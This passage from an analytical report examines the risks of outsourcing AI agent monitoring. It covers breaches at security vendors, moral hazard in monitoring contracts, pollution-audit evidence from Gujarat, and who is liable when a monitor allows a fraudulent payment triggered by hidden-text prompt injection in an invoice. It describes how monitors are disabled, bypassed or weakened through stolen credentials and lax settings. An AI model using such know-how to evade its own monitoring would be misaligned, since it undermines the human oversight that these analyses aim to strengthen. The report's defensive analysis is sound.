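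In the Cloud Hopper spying campaign, the Chinese group APT10 broke into IT service providers and used the providers' access to copy confidential material from their clients. PwC and BAE Systems described the campaign publicly in April 2017. According to a US indictment from December 2018, the campaign had begun by 2014 and had victims in at least 12 countries.

Ransomware victims know within hours that something is wrong, because the attacker tells them. Someone who used a monitor to approve a few chosen payments would want everything to keep running, as a spy does. Cloud Hopper is therefore a better guide than ransomware to how long that kind of misuse might last. Security Affairs cites a report that an earlier breach at ConnectWise, involving its remote access tool ScreenConnect, began in August 2024 and went unnoticed until May 2025.

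Other attacks through such tools stayed small. In August 2026 N-able, which makes a competing remote management product, fixed a flaw that attackers had begun exploiting two days earlier. Sophos found one compromised organisation among its customers and no sign that the attack had spread widely. In November, security firms linked break-ins at almost 50 organisations to ScreenConnect. ConnectWise traced the problem to another developer's add-on, which it found in about 400 environments (Greig, 2026, *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations*). ConnectWise disabled the add-on in those environments, but customers who ran ScreenConnect on their own servers had to disable it themselves, and some may have taken longer.

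### Break-ins that involved security firms

Intruders have used a monitor's powers against the company it was protecting, though in the known cases they got in through a customer or a service provider, not the vendor. Huntress' *Plain Text Passwords* describes an intruder who found recovery codes for a company's Huntress account in a file on an employee's desktop. The intruder used the codes to enter the company's Huntress portal and began closing its security reports and removing computers that Huntress had isolated from the network. A company that runs its own monitor faces the same danger if someone steals an administrator's login.

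Attackers had gone further in 2019. After gaining administrator access at IT service providers, they uninstalled Webroot and ESET security software, according to IT Pro's *Hackers target MSPs to launch ‘supply chain’ ransomware attacks*. In a separate incident, they used Webroot's management console to install malware on clients' computers. They could do this because Webroot had built the console to run commands remotely, which is useful for repairs.

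Security firms have also lost customers' data directly. In September 2025, attackers got into the cloud backups of SonicWall, a firewall maker. A Western Australian government advisory, WASOC's *SonicWall Cloud Backup Security Incident* (2025), reported SonicWall's finding that the attackers had reached files belonging to "a subset of customers". The passwords in the files were encrypted, but other details could help someone get into the customers' firewalls. SonicWall later said the breach affected every device that used the backup service. Heath Renfrow of the recovery firm Fenix24 told SC Media that such increases are common because the first figure usually covers only what investigators had confirmed by then.

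In June 2026, attackers stole some of Huntress's own records through a supplier, the market research platform Klue. Klue had never disabled a credential it created for a project it later abandoned, and the attackers used that credential to reach data in systems that Klue's customers had connected to the platform. TechNadu's *Klue Supply Chain Breach* reports that the stolen data included Huntress's records in Salesforce, which it uses to track its customers. A customer list can help a criminal plan fraud, but it gives no control over the monitoring. The breach also came through a supplier that a company might never have heard of, even if it had checked Huntress's security carefully.

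The public record shows little more than possible exposure for vendors of agent monitoring. SOCRadar's list of organisations matched to the Trivy data includes Cisco, which sells an agent monitor, and Zscaler, which CrowdStrike has agreed to buy partly for its role in securing agents. As with the others on the list, a match suggests that the campaign captured files from their build systems, but does not show whether anyone used those files.

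### Are vendors harder to break into than their customers?

Security vendors employ specialists and most small companies don't, so a vendor's systems should be harder to break into than the wholesaler's. Some past attacks support this. LiteLLM Cloud was not compromised in an attack that caught companies running the same software themselves, and Kaseya's hosted service was not compromised in the attack that hit its customers' own servers. A monitoring vendor, Huntress, also confirmed the ConnectWise intrusions and alerted at least one service provider to a customer who had a product from the affected range.

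But specialist firms make ordinary mistakes. Aqua didn't replace all of its credentials, and Klue forgot a credential. Raissipour told Kovar that ConnectWise had known that a few accounts in its test environment lacked a second login step, though he didn't say that the attackers had used them.

Just before using the vendor's stolen credential, the ConnectWise attackers spent four days trying to guess their way into 327 accounts at eight organisations. Kapko reports that Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts and no successes. The next day, the attackers used the credential to get into at least 162 tenants in under two and a half hours. The comparison is loose, because the eight organisations may have been better defended than ConnectWise's customers. It still shows why an attacker might prefer a well-defended vendor to many moderately defended customers. A single break-in at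 the vendor is worth a great deal of effort, and it becomes more valuable with each customer the vendor signs.

A lower risk at the vendor isn't enough to make the buyer safer, because the buyer keeps its own risk. The wholesaler's ledger, agents and bank login stay where they were, and the vendor adds another way in. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the wholesaler has a 2% chance each year of a serious break-in through its own systems and a 0.5% chance of one through the vendor. Its total risk is then

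1 − (0.98 × 0.995) ≈ 2.5%

Although the vendor is four times safer than the wholesaler, hiring it leaves the wholesaler worse off unless the monitor prevents about a quarter of the break-ins the wholesaler would otherwise suffer. A good monitor might well do that. Liu and colleagues found that the universities they studied suffered fewer breaches when they outsourced their security, and the count presumably included any breaches that came through the vendor. If the wholesaler would otherwise run its own monitor, the vendor compares more favorably, since an in-house monitor also depends on outside software and has administrators whose logins can leak.

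The vendor's powers affect this sum as much as its defences do. If the vendor can only return verdicts, most break-ins at the vendor would need a second step before the wholesaler lost money, and the 0.5% might fall to 0.05%. If the vendor's software runs with full privileges on the wholesaler's servers, the whole 0.5% applies.

Like an outage, a break-in at a shared vendor could affect every customer at once, and they would all need investigators at the same time.

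### What a count of breaches would need

A list of incidents can show what is possible but not how likely it is. The published figures also measure different things.

| Incident | Published figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup | At least 162 | Tenants in which Huntress confirmed unauthorised access |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup | More than 2,250 | Tenants that the attackers tried to enter |
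| cPGuard | About 2,950 | Servers that ran the false update |
| Trivy and LiteLLM | More than 2,500 | Organisations whose files probably appear in the stolen data |
| Kaseya | Up to 1,500 | Businesses hit by ransomware, by Kaseya's estimate |

One hosting company may own dozens of the cPGuard servers, and some of the 2,500 organisations may have lost nothing of value. A useful count would give separate figures for customers who were exposed, customers whose systems the attackers entered, and customers who suffered a loss. It would also distinguish the theft of sales records from attackers gaining control of systems, because otherwise Huntress's loss through Klue and the cPGuard update would each count as one breach of a security firm.

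Calculating the share of customers affected requires the number at risk. The 162 tenants that Huntress confirmed would be about 3% of the total if 5,000 tenants had the ConnectWise application, and about 0.3% if 50,000 did. Huntress could see only the tenants it monitors, so 162 is a minimum.

The number of vendors and their time in business matter just as much. Suppose the 21 commercial products in Agent Security Index's directory came from 21 separate vendors, each in business for a year with no break-in. Even if each vendor's true risk were 13% a year, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that none of them had a break-in that year. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below 1% would take about 14 years without a break-in at any of the 21 vendors. These figures assume that every break-in becomes public, which Cloud Hopper gives good reason to doubt.

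Determining whether outsourcing adds risk would also require comparing the count with one for similar companies that run their own monitors, searched just as thoroughly. That is hard to do because a failure at a vendor with thousands of customers attracts outside investigators and journalists, while a company that builds its own monitor may never discover that an intruder has switched it off, and would have little reason to announce it. Until someone collects such data, a buyer can learn more from the permissions a vendor asks for than from the vendor's clean record.

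## Does the vendor profit from catching dangerous actions?

A vendor can fail its customers by not looking hard enough for dangerous actions, even if it never has an outage or a break-in. Looking harder costs the vendor money, but customers usually pay the same fee regardless and can't easily tell how hard the vendor is looking. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the consequences and the effort is hard to observe.

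### What the buyer notices

A vendor can save money by having its detector read only part of each message, or by waiting a few months before retraining it on a new kind of prompt injection. The buyer still gets a verdict on every tool call, and on most days the verdicts look the same as before.

The buyer also finds out about wrongly blocked actions sooner than wrongly allowed ones. When the monitor wrongly holds one of the wholesaler's payments, a clerk notices the same day and complains. When it lets a fraudulent payment through, the log shows an ordinary "allow", and the wholesaler learns of the mistake only when the real supplier asks for its money a few weeks later. The wholesaler then has to work out whether the agent, the monitor or a clerk was at fault. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the wholesaler may never hear about it.

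Suppose the wholesaler's agent makes 10,000 payments a month and ten of them are fraudulent. A missed fraud costs $4,800 and a wrongly held payment costs $2 of a clerk's time. The vendor can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Frauds stopped | Frauds missed | Good payments held | Monthly cost to the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 1 | 300 | $5,400 |
| Lax | 6 | 4 | 20 | $19,240 |

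The strict setting saves the wholesaler nearly $14,000 a month, but it holds 15 times as many payments, which gives the accounts department more to complain about. A vendor that judged its work by the number of complaints would choose the lax setting.

Speed and uptime add to the pressure because customers can measure both and contracts often promise them. A more thorough check takes longer, so more verdicts miss the time limit. Customers see those timeouts in their logs but have no comparable record of the attacks that the slower check would have caught.

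### A vendor with capped liability

A larger company has agents that could cause a loss of $10 million, for instance by leaking medical records. For $50,000 a year its vendor could write and maintain detection rules specific to this company, which would cut the yearly chance of the loss from 5% to 2%. The expected saving is

(0.05 − 0.02) × $10,000,000 = $300,000 a year

That is six times the cost. But suppose the contract caps the vendor's liability at $200,000, about a year's fees, and the cap holds up in court. The vendor's own saving is then

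(0.05 − 0.02) × $200,000 = $6,000 a year

The vendor would spend $50,000 to save $6,000. The work would pay for itself only if a missed leak cost the vendor at least $50,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $1.67 million. The buyer could pay the extra $50,000 itself and still come out well ahead, but it would have to trust the vendor to spend the money on better detection.

In practice a vendor may owe far less than $200,000. *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing* (Hui, Ke and colleagues, 2019) surveyed the contracts of eight managed security providers. For several services, Dell SecureWorks offered a refund of one thirtieth of a month's charge, and BT offered at most half a month's charge. On a contract worth $200,000 a year, the Dell SecureWorks refund would be about $556, so the better rules would save the vendor about $17 a year in refunds. IBM's premium service paid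 up to $50,000 a month for breaches. With a single $50,000 payment, the saving would rise to $1,500. These contracts cover older kinds of security service, and vendors of agent monitoring may offer different terms.

The vendor has more financial reason to do work that protects many customers. If a $50,000 improvement to a shared detector protected every customer, and each faced the same risk, the vendor would save $6,000 per customer and recover its costs with nine customers. Moral hazard should therefore be weakest for shared detectors and strongest for work that helps only one buyer, such as learning which suppliers may change their bank details. The vendor would still spend too little on shared detectors. With 1,000 customers it would save $6 million, so it would turn down a $10 million improvement that saved its customers $300 million.

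### Reputation and renewal

Vendors can fairly reply that compensation is the smallest part of what a failure costs them, because a customer that loses $10 million will probably leave, and others may follow. If each customer brings the vendor $100,000 a year in profit and would otherwise stay five more years, losing one costs the vendor $500,000.

| What a missed leak costs the vendor | Total | Yearly saving from better rules |
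|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| Compensation and this customer | $700,000 | $21,000 |
| Compensation and three customers | $1.7 million | $51,000 |

The $50,000 would be worth spending only if the vendor would lose at least three customers over one leak. That assumes everyone learns of the leak and blames the monitor. If that happens only half the time, the vendor would have to lose at least seven.

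Vendors' reputations can also recover from public failures. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers in July 2024, yet in November 2026 the company agreed to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in shares. A missed attack on one customer gets far less attention than a worldwide outage. CrowdStrike is a single case, though, and a start-up with 20 customers could hardly survive a failure that a large firm can absorb.

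Wanting the contract renewed can even give the vendor a reason to detect less. If a leak would cost the vendor only compensation and this customer's business, better rules save it $21,000 a year. But if those rules also produce false alarms that raise the yearly chance of this customer leaving by five percentage points, they cost the vendor 5% of $500,000, or $25,000 a year, in lost renewals. The vendor would then be better off keeping the old rules, even if replacing them were free.

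### When the buyer can be careless too

Making the vendor pay for the whole loss could make the buyer careless, and security also depends on the buyer. In 2013 the American retailer Target lost more than 100 million customer records, which cost it $148 million. As Hui and colleagues recount, its vendor FireEye had apparently detected the attack and alerted Target, which took no action. A monitor that blocks actions by itself doesn't depend on anyone reading an alert, but a buyer whose losses are fully covered might still neglect its list of approved suppliers or give its agents more access than they need.

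Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, model this problem, in which neither side can see how hard the other is working. They examine the usual contract, in which the vendor refunds part of the loss after a breach. If *P* is the chance of a breach, *L* is the loss and *r* is the share that the vendor refunds, the expected losses are

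vendor: *r* × *P* × *L*

buyer: (1 − *r*) × *P* × *L*

The vendor takes full care only if the refund *r* is 1, and the buyer only if it is 0, so no refund can make both take full care. Hui and colleagues consider a case where protection fails unless both sides do their part, as when a good detector needs good rules from the buyer. Under their assumptions about costs, the best refund is 50%. Each side then makes half the ideal effort, and half the benefit of protection is lost.

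Lee and colleagues' solution is to have the vendor compensate its other customers after a breach. In a simple version with three customers, if the wholesaler suffered a loss, the vendor would pay the other two. The vendor would then have a strong reason to prevent breaches, and so would the wholesaler, because it would get nothing. In the model, this brings out the best effort from everyone once a vendor has at least two customers. But a finance director seems unlikely to sign such a contract, and none of the eight providers' contracts has anything like it.

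Hui and colleagues propose something closer to ordinary practice. The vendor compensates the buyer in full, but only if the buyer met a standard written into the contract. For the wholesaler, the standard might be that it kept its supplier list up to date and set payments to fail closed. The buyer meets the standard to keep its compensation, and the vendor works hard because it would have to pay. Nobody has to measure the vendor's effort. An investigator has to check the buyer's conduct after a breach, but the contract still works if the investigator makes small mistakes. Most of the surveyed providers already attached such conditions to much smaller payments.

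The result fails under any cap on the vendor's liability, because the vendor then chooses its effort as if the loss were no larger than the cap, which in the earlier example is 2% of the real loss. Hui and colleagues find that their contract still does better than payments to other customers, because the cap reduces the vendor's effort but not the buyer's. They expect caps to persist anyway, since a vendor that accepted full liability would charge more than most customers would pay.

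Both models also assume that the two sides know how much each measure costs and how far it reduces the chance of a breach, but nobody has reliable figures on either for AI agents. Hui and colleagues further assume a single vendor, whereas buyers of agent monitoring can choose among about 20 commercial products. Competition might push vendors to accept more liability, or to focus on price, speed and convenience, which buyers can compare more easily. A refund of any size also depends on someone noticing the breach, which is the hardest assumption to satisfy.

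### Looking for its own mistakes

A vendor that reviews the agents' logs may find a payment that its own inline check should have stopped. Reporting it could cost the vendor $200,000 and its contract renewal, but the vendor will probably pay nothing if it never reviews the logs.

Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2014), in *Outsourcing Information Security*, study this conflict in ordinary IT security. In their model, neither the customer nor the provider can be sure whether a breach has happened, and finding out takes specialised work. Customers normally hire one provider to both prevent and detect breaches. Cezar and colleagues show that this gives the provider a strong reason to neglect detection.

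If the customer hires a second provider for detection, that firm has no mistakes of its own to hide. But the interests of the customer and its providers then differ in other ways. For example, a detection firm paid a bonus for each breach would gain nothing from helping to prevent breaches. The customer also loses the benefit of having one firm handle both prevention and detection and use what it learns from each to improve the other. Cezar and colleagues conclude that two providers may be worse than one, and they propose a different contract that outperforms both arrangements in several respects.

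Prevention and detection aren't fully separate in agent monitoring, because an inline check has to recognise a fraudulent payment to stop it. The conflict of interest arises when one vendor provides both the inline check and the later log review, which many products combine. A separate log-review firm would have no reason to overlook the inline monitor's misses, but the buyer would have to send its transcripts to a second company. The two firms would also have to share their findings, or the inline monitor would keep missing the same attack.

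### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on who should pay a monitor comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, many polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports.

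But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The average audit fee was about $480, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800 to carry out, so many auditors were probably inventing at least some of their readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of the plants followed new rules:

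- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. The colleges were not allowed to compete for these audits.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to those of the colleges earned more.

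Under the old rules, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Auditors favoured figures just under the limit, which look acceptable without looking too good. This pattern is clearest in the readings for airborne dust from boilers.

| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |

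Across all pollutants, the new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement came from the new rules rather than from better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. The estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of a few extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

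Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but there was no separate comparison group for that step. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business despite the repeat visits.

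### From factories to agents

The wholesaler loses its own money when a monitor misses a fraud, so unlike a plant in Gujarat, it has no reason to want a lenient monitor. The plant wanted a lenient report because the people who breathed the dust bore most of the harm. The wholesaler might still get a lenient monitor by accident.

Some buyers are more like the plants. A company may install a monitor mainly because a large customer or an insurer insists on one, and the harm from a missed leak may fall on the people whose records its agents handle. Such a company wants a monitor that satisfies the customer or insurer and rarely interrupts work, so a vendor could win its business by being known for few interruptions.

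A vendor may be most tempted to please its largest customers. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. A monitoring vendor that earns a third of its revenue from one customer would face a similar temptation if that customer asked for fewer interruptions.

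An insurer or an industry body could copy the Gujarat arrangement by choosing the vendor and paying it from a common fund. No such scheme seems to exist for agent monitoring. Random assignment would be awkward, since each monitor has to be adapted to the buyer's platform and rules. A simpler option for a large company is to let its risk department choose and pay the vendor.

Repeat checks are easier to arrange for agents in one respect, because a second reviewer can look at exactly the same logged tool call. A college checking a plant audit had to send staff to the plant, usually within a couple of weeks, and hope that conditions hadn't changed.

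But random checks find much less when violations are rare. In Gujarat, about 44% of the repeat readings from plants under the old rules were over the limit, so even a small sample revealed false reports. Suppose one tool call in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor misses a tenth of those. Then about one allowed call in 100,000 is harmful, and a random sample of 10,000 allowed calls has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. A checker would learn more by sending the monitor harmful test actions.

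### A platform that monitors its own agents

A platform supplier that monitors its own agents judges its own product, as Microsoft does when Defender checks agents built in Copilot Studio. Microsoft earns money when customers use more agents, and every blocked action interrupts an agent's work. If an agent does something harmful with no attacker involved, finding the platform at fault would also embarrass Microsoft, but not an outside vendor.

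Microsoft argues for the arrangement on the grounds that Defender sees each planned action in context before it runs, treats every tool call as a "high-value, high-risk event", and doesn't require customers to change how their agents work. These are real advantages for detecting dangerous actions, but they don't show whether Microsoft has good reasons to look for them. All three of Microsoft's examples involve an attacker, which is natural in an article about attacks, but they don't show how Defender would treat an agent that went wrong by itself.

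The conflict probably matters less for blocking dangerous actions than for investigating them afterwards. A publicised disaster could cost Microsoft far more than the $1.67 million that would have changed the small vendor's decision, because customers might leave the whole platform. Microsoft therefore has a strong reason to stop obvious attacks. But the same risk gives it less reason to search old logs for failures that no customer has noticed, much like the single provider in Cezar and colleagues' model.

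Microsoft also notifies the user and, in most cases, the security team when it blocks an action, but missed attacks produce no such notice. Customers who doubt Defender can use another company's monitor with Copilot Studio, which is the strongest answer to the charge of self-interest. OpenAI has dealt with the same conflict differently, by letting METR and Redwood Research test its internal monitor.

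### A vendor that also sells the remedy

Moral hazard leads a vendor to warn too little, but a vendor with something else to sell may have reason to warn too much. Hui and colleagues note that a security provider may exaggerate a customer's risk to sell more protection than the customer needs, and that the customer may be unable to judge the advice. Patients have the same difficulty with doctors, and car owners with mechanics.

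False alarms can then look like successes. At the error rate Waibl and colleagues measured for Lakera Guard, a vendor that checked 10,000 invoices, ten of them containing attacks, could report about 1,450 "threats blocked", of which only about ten would be real. A buyer who believed the report might well agree to a more expensive service.

A vendor that also tests agents has a subtler conflict of interest. If CrowdStrike completes its planned purchases of Fiddler AI and Dreadnode, it will sell both filters for agents and simulated attacks on them. It could then attack a customer's agents, report the weaknesses and sell the monitor that fixes them. It could also choose test attacks that its own monitor catches. There is no sign that CrowdStrike intends either. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges that repeated the readings could not take over the auditors' business, so they had nothing to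 gain from finding fault.

Vendors reply that the combination improves protection. People who simulate attacks learn which ones succeed and can tell the people who build the detector. A similar argument supports F5's purchase of Zenity. Cezar and colleagues' model partly supports the vendors, because in it splitting related work between firms can leave the customer worse off.

American law restricts the other services that financial auditors and credit rating agencies may sell to the companies they judge. A buyer of agent monitoring could apply a narrower version of that rule. It could buy the monitor and the clean-up service from the same vendor, but pay a firm that sells neither to test whether the monitor works.

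## Who pays when the monitor misses a harmful action or fails?

Suppose the wholesaler owes a supplier $480,000. A fraudster sends an invoice in the supplier's name with a new bank account in hidden text, and the wholesaler's agent requests the transfer. The monitor allows it, and the money is gone by the time the real supplier asks to be paid. The wholesaler would probably bear most of this loss because it still owes the supplier, the monitoring vendor's contract probably caps the vendor's liability, and the wholesaler's insurer may argue that the policy doesn't cover this kind of fraud.

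No court appears to have decided a claim over an action that an agent monitor missed. The closest lawsuits concern CrowdStrike's faulty update, a help desk that gave passwords to an attacker, and Trustwave, a security firm that worked for companies handling payment cards. None is known to have produced a final ruling on whether the vendor was at fault.

### Who can claim from whom

The supplier has the simplest claim, because it delivered the goods and the wholesaler's payment to a stranger doesn't settle the debt. The wholesaler is unlikely to avoid the debt by blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

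The wholesaler has a better defence if the fraudster wrote from the supplier's own hacked email account. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer bought 20 vehicles from another dealer but paid a fraudster for them. A US appeals court sent the case back to the lower court to decide which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud.

Once the wholesaler has paid the supplier, it will want to recover the money from someone else.

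| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier against wholesaler | The debt, and that the money never arrived | Usually none, unless the supplier's email was hacked |
| Wholesaler against monitoring vendor | That the vendor broke a promise in the contract, and that this caused the loss | Narrow promises and a liability cap |
| Wholesaler against agent supplier | That the agent fell short of what its supplier promised, and that this caused the loss | Warnings that agents can be tricked, and another cap |
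| Supplier or other outsider against monitoring vendor | That the vendor owed them a duty of care, was careless and caused the loss | Courts seldom compensate strangers for purely financial losses |

Each company can blame another. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act divides obligations among the company that supplies the model, the company that builds a system on it and the company that uses the system. The paper argues that agents widen the gaps in what these companies know about each other's work. A monitoring vendor adds a fourth party. Three of the companies could then make different arguments that are all correct. The model's supplier could argue that the model followed the text it received, the platform that it had offered a setting to hold payments, and the vendor that the wholesaler never gave it a list of approved accounts.

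People who aren't customers of security vendors have had little success suing them. Airline passengers whose flights were delayed or cancelled sued CrowdStrike over its 2024 update. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in June 2025, and in May 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in a one-word opinion. The Texas court had relied on a law that bars many state-law claims about airline services, so the result is weak evidence of how the wholesaler's supplier would fare.

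### How the payment got through

Who bears the loss depends on why the monitor didn't stop the payment.

| What happened | Who is most exposed |
|---|---|
| The monitor checked the payment and wrongly allowed it | The vendor, if a competent monitor would have blocked it |
| The monitor answered too late, and the platform let the payment go ahead | The wholesaler, if it had left the platform set to fail open |
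| The monitor could only observe, because nobody had switched on blocking | The wholesaler, or whoever set up the monitor for it |
| The monitor replied "block", and the platform paid anyway | The platform's supplier |
| The wholesaler had exempted the account from checks | The wholesaler |

Even in the first row, the vendor may argue that the missed check was never part of its job. CrowdStrike's monitor for Copilot Studio, for example, analyses only the tool's name and the values in the call. If the only sign of fraud was in the invoice, the vendor could say it never agreed to read invoices.

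Cognizant, an IT services company, has used this defence against the consumer goods maker Clorox. Clorox says that in 2023 an attacker phoned the service desk Cognizant ran for it, asked for login details and received them. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes Cognizant's reply that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services" and not to manage cybersecurity.

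### Would a competent monitor have blocked it?

The wholesaler also has to show that the vendor's carelessness caused the loss. Even good monitors miss some attacks, so the miss alone doesn't prove that the vendor was careless. And if it was, a careful vendor might still have missed the same invoice.

In most civil cases, the claimant must show that its account is more likely true than not. Suppose a competent monitor misses 8% of attacks like this one, about the rate that Waibl and colleagues measured for the free detector PIGuard. The wholesaler's vendor let its detector go out of date, and it now misses 12%. If the 12 attacks it misses in every 100 include the eight that a competent monitor would miss, a competent monitor would have stopped only four of the 12, or one in three. That is less than even odds, so on these figures alone the wholesaler loses its case even though the vendor was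 careless.

More generally, if *c* is the share of attacks that a competent monitor misses and *v* the share that the vendor misses, the chance that competent work would have stopped a particular missed attack is

1 − *c* / *v*

This probability exceeds one half only if the vendor misses more than twice as many attacks as a competent monitor. American courts have used similar reasoning in toxic chemical cases, where some require evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk of a disease.

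How the customer would have responded to a block also matters. If the vendor misses 20% of attacks, the formula gives a 60% chance that a competent monitor would have held the payment. But if the wholesaler's clerks release half of the fraudulent payments they review, the chance that the money would have been saved falls to 30%. Target's apparent failure to act on FireEye's alert in 2013 shows that a customer mishandling a warning is a realistic concern.

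Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against CrowdStrike is a similar dispute. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights after the faulty update, far more than any other US airline. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update without basic testing or a staged rollout. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help. United Airlines cancelled more than 1,600 flights after the same update, and the gap between the two airlines somewhat supports CrowdStrike's argument. But their systems and schedules differ, and Delta would not have needed to recover if the update had not been faulty. A court could find CrowdStrike responsible for the first day's cancellations but not for all of those later in the week.

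### Whose logs show it

The best evidence would come from an expert replaying the original message through the version of the detector that handled it, then through several competing detectors. If the competitors all block the payment, the wholesaler has a much stronger case than any average miss rate could give it, and if they all allow it, the vendor has the stronger case.

A replay needs records from several companies.

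| Question | Where the answer is likely to be |
|---|---|
| What did the invoice contain, including hidden text? | The wholesaler's email system |
| What did the agent ask the monitor to approve, and when did the answer arrive? | The platform's audit log |
| Which detector and rules produced the verdict? | The vendor's systems |
| Who last changed the settings? | The platform's and the vendor's administration logs |
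| Did anyone see a warning? | The wholesaler's own records and staff |

The vendor holds the records that matter most to a claim against it. In a lawsuit, the wholesaler can usually force the vendor to hand over relevant documents, but only those that still exist. A vendor that changes its detector every few days may not keep the old versions. If a buyer has chosen to log only metadata for privacy, CrowdStrike may not have the text that its monitor judged. Some AI models also give different answers to the same message, so rerunning the monitor once is weak evidence of how it responded the first time.

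Clorox has unusually direct evidence. Its complaint includes partial transcripts that it says show the attacker talking to Cognizant's staff. A judge can read such a conversation and see whether anyone checked the caller's identity. A monitor's "allow" decision and confidence score give a judge much less evidence.

### What the contract promises

A security contract usually promises how the product will perform, in a clause called a warranty, and disclaims any other promises. CrowdStrike, which owns the agent monitor Pangea, says in its report for the quarter to April 30, 2026 that it typically warrants its cloud services to perform "in a manner consistent with general industry standards" and broadly as its help documentation describes. The report doesn't mention a share of attacks that the products must catch, and no vendor of agent monitoring seems to guarantee one publicly. The wholesaler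 would therefore have to prove what the industry's standards are, and the industry is only a few years old.

A guaranteed detection rate would be difficult to write into a contract. The customer and vendor would have to agree on a set of test attacks, and the vendor could train its detector on them. The rate can't be measured on real attacks because nobody knows how many the monitor missed.

The contract is also likely to limit what the vendor pays for a breach. Nair's *California Supreme Court Strikes Willful Injury Limitation in BBQ Sauce Manufacturing Dispute* quotes a typical limit from a contract to make barbecue sauce. Neither company would owe the other for lost profits or indirect losses, and total liability could not exceed the larger of the two companies' revenue from the products over the previous 24 months. Software contracts commonly base the cap on the customer's fees.

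If the wholesaler pays $20,000 a year for its monitor and the cap is one year's fees, it can recover at most about 4% of the $480,000. It might not get even that, because the vendor could argue that the stolen money is an indirect loss and that the direct loss from a bad monitor is only the fee. The wholesaler would reply that it had paid the vendor to stop such payments. The wholesaler's argument seems stronger, but the outcome would depend on the contract's wording and the governing law.

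The service-level agreement (SLA), which sets out promises about uptime and the remedy for breaking them, helps even less. If the vendor promised 99.9% uptime and a credit of 10% of the monthly fee for any month below that, the wholesaler would get a $167 credit for a month that fell short. A 43-minute outage in a 30-day month would be within the promise and earn no credit, even if the fraudulent payment went through during those minutes. A wrong "allow" normally counts as uptime because the monitor responded.

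Some vendors offer more than this. CrowdStrike gives customers of its managed service, Falcon Complete, a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a breach, subject to conditions, and it has bought insurance against the claims. It has reported no material costs from its warranties or its promises to cover customers' legal losses. This could be because the service works well or because the conditions are hard to meet. CrowdStrike's report doesn't give the number of claims, so readers can't tell which from the report.

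The wholesaler may also want to end its contract early. Customers can't cancel most CrowdStrike subscriptions, which run for one to three years, but they can generally end them if CrowdStrike fails to perform. The wholesaler would again have to show that the miss was a failure to perform and not a miss to be expected from any monitor.

### Getting past the cap

Buyers with large losses usually argue that the cap doesn't apply. Contracts often contain exceptions, called carve-outs, and courts refuse to enforce some limits whatever the contract provides. In the 2025 barbecue sauce case, the California Supreme Court refused to let a contract limit damages for wilful injury. It left companies free to limit what they owe for an ordinary breach of contract, so a vendor that missed an attack by mistake would keep its cap.

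Gross negligence is an extreme departure from ordinary care that falls short of deliberate harm. Many contracts and some courts exclude it from the liability cap. Both of the large current lawsuits against providers rely on claims of gross negligence.

Clorox is suing Cognizant for about $380 million. It originally claimed breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. In March 2026 a California judge removed the misrepresentation claim but let most of the case continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The companies' 2013 contract capped damages, except for gross negligence and duties concerning data. According to the law firm Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?*, the judge declined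 to strike out the $380 million claim at this stage and treated the handling of login details as a critical security function rather than routine administration. Hunton also notes that contract terms have changed since 2013, so a company signing today may not get the same exceptions.

The exception for data might not help the wholesaler anyway. Its agent sent money to the wrong account but disclosed no personal records, so the wholesaler would have to prove gross negligence.

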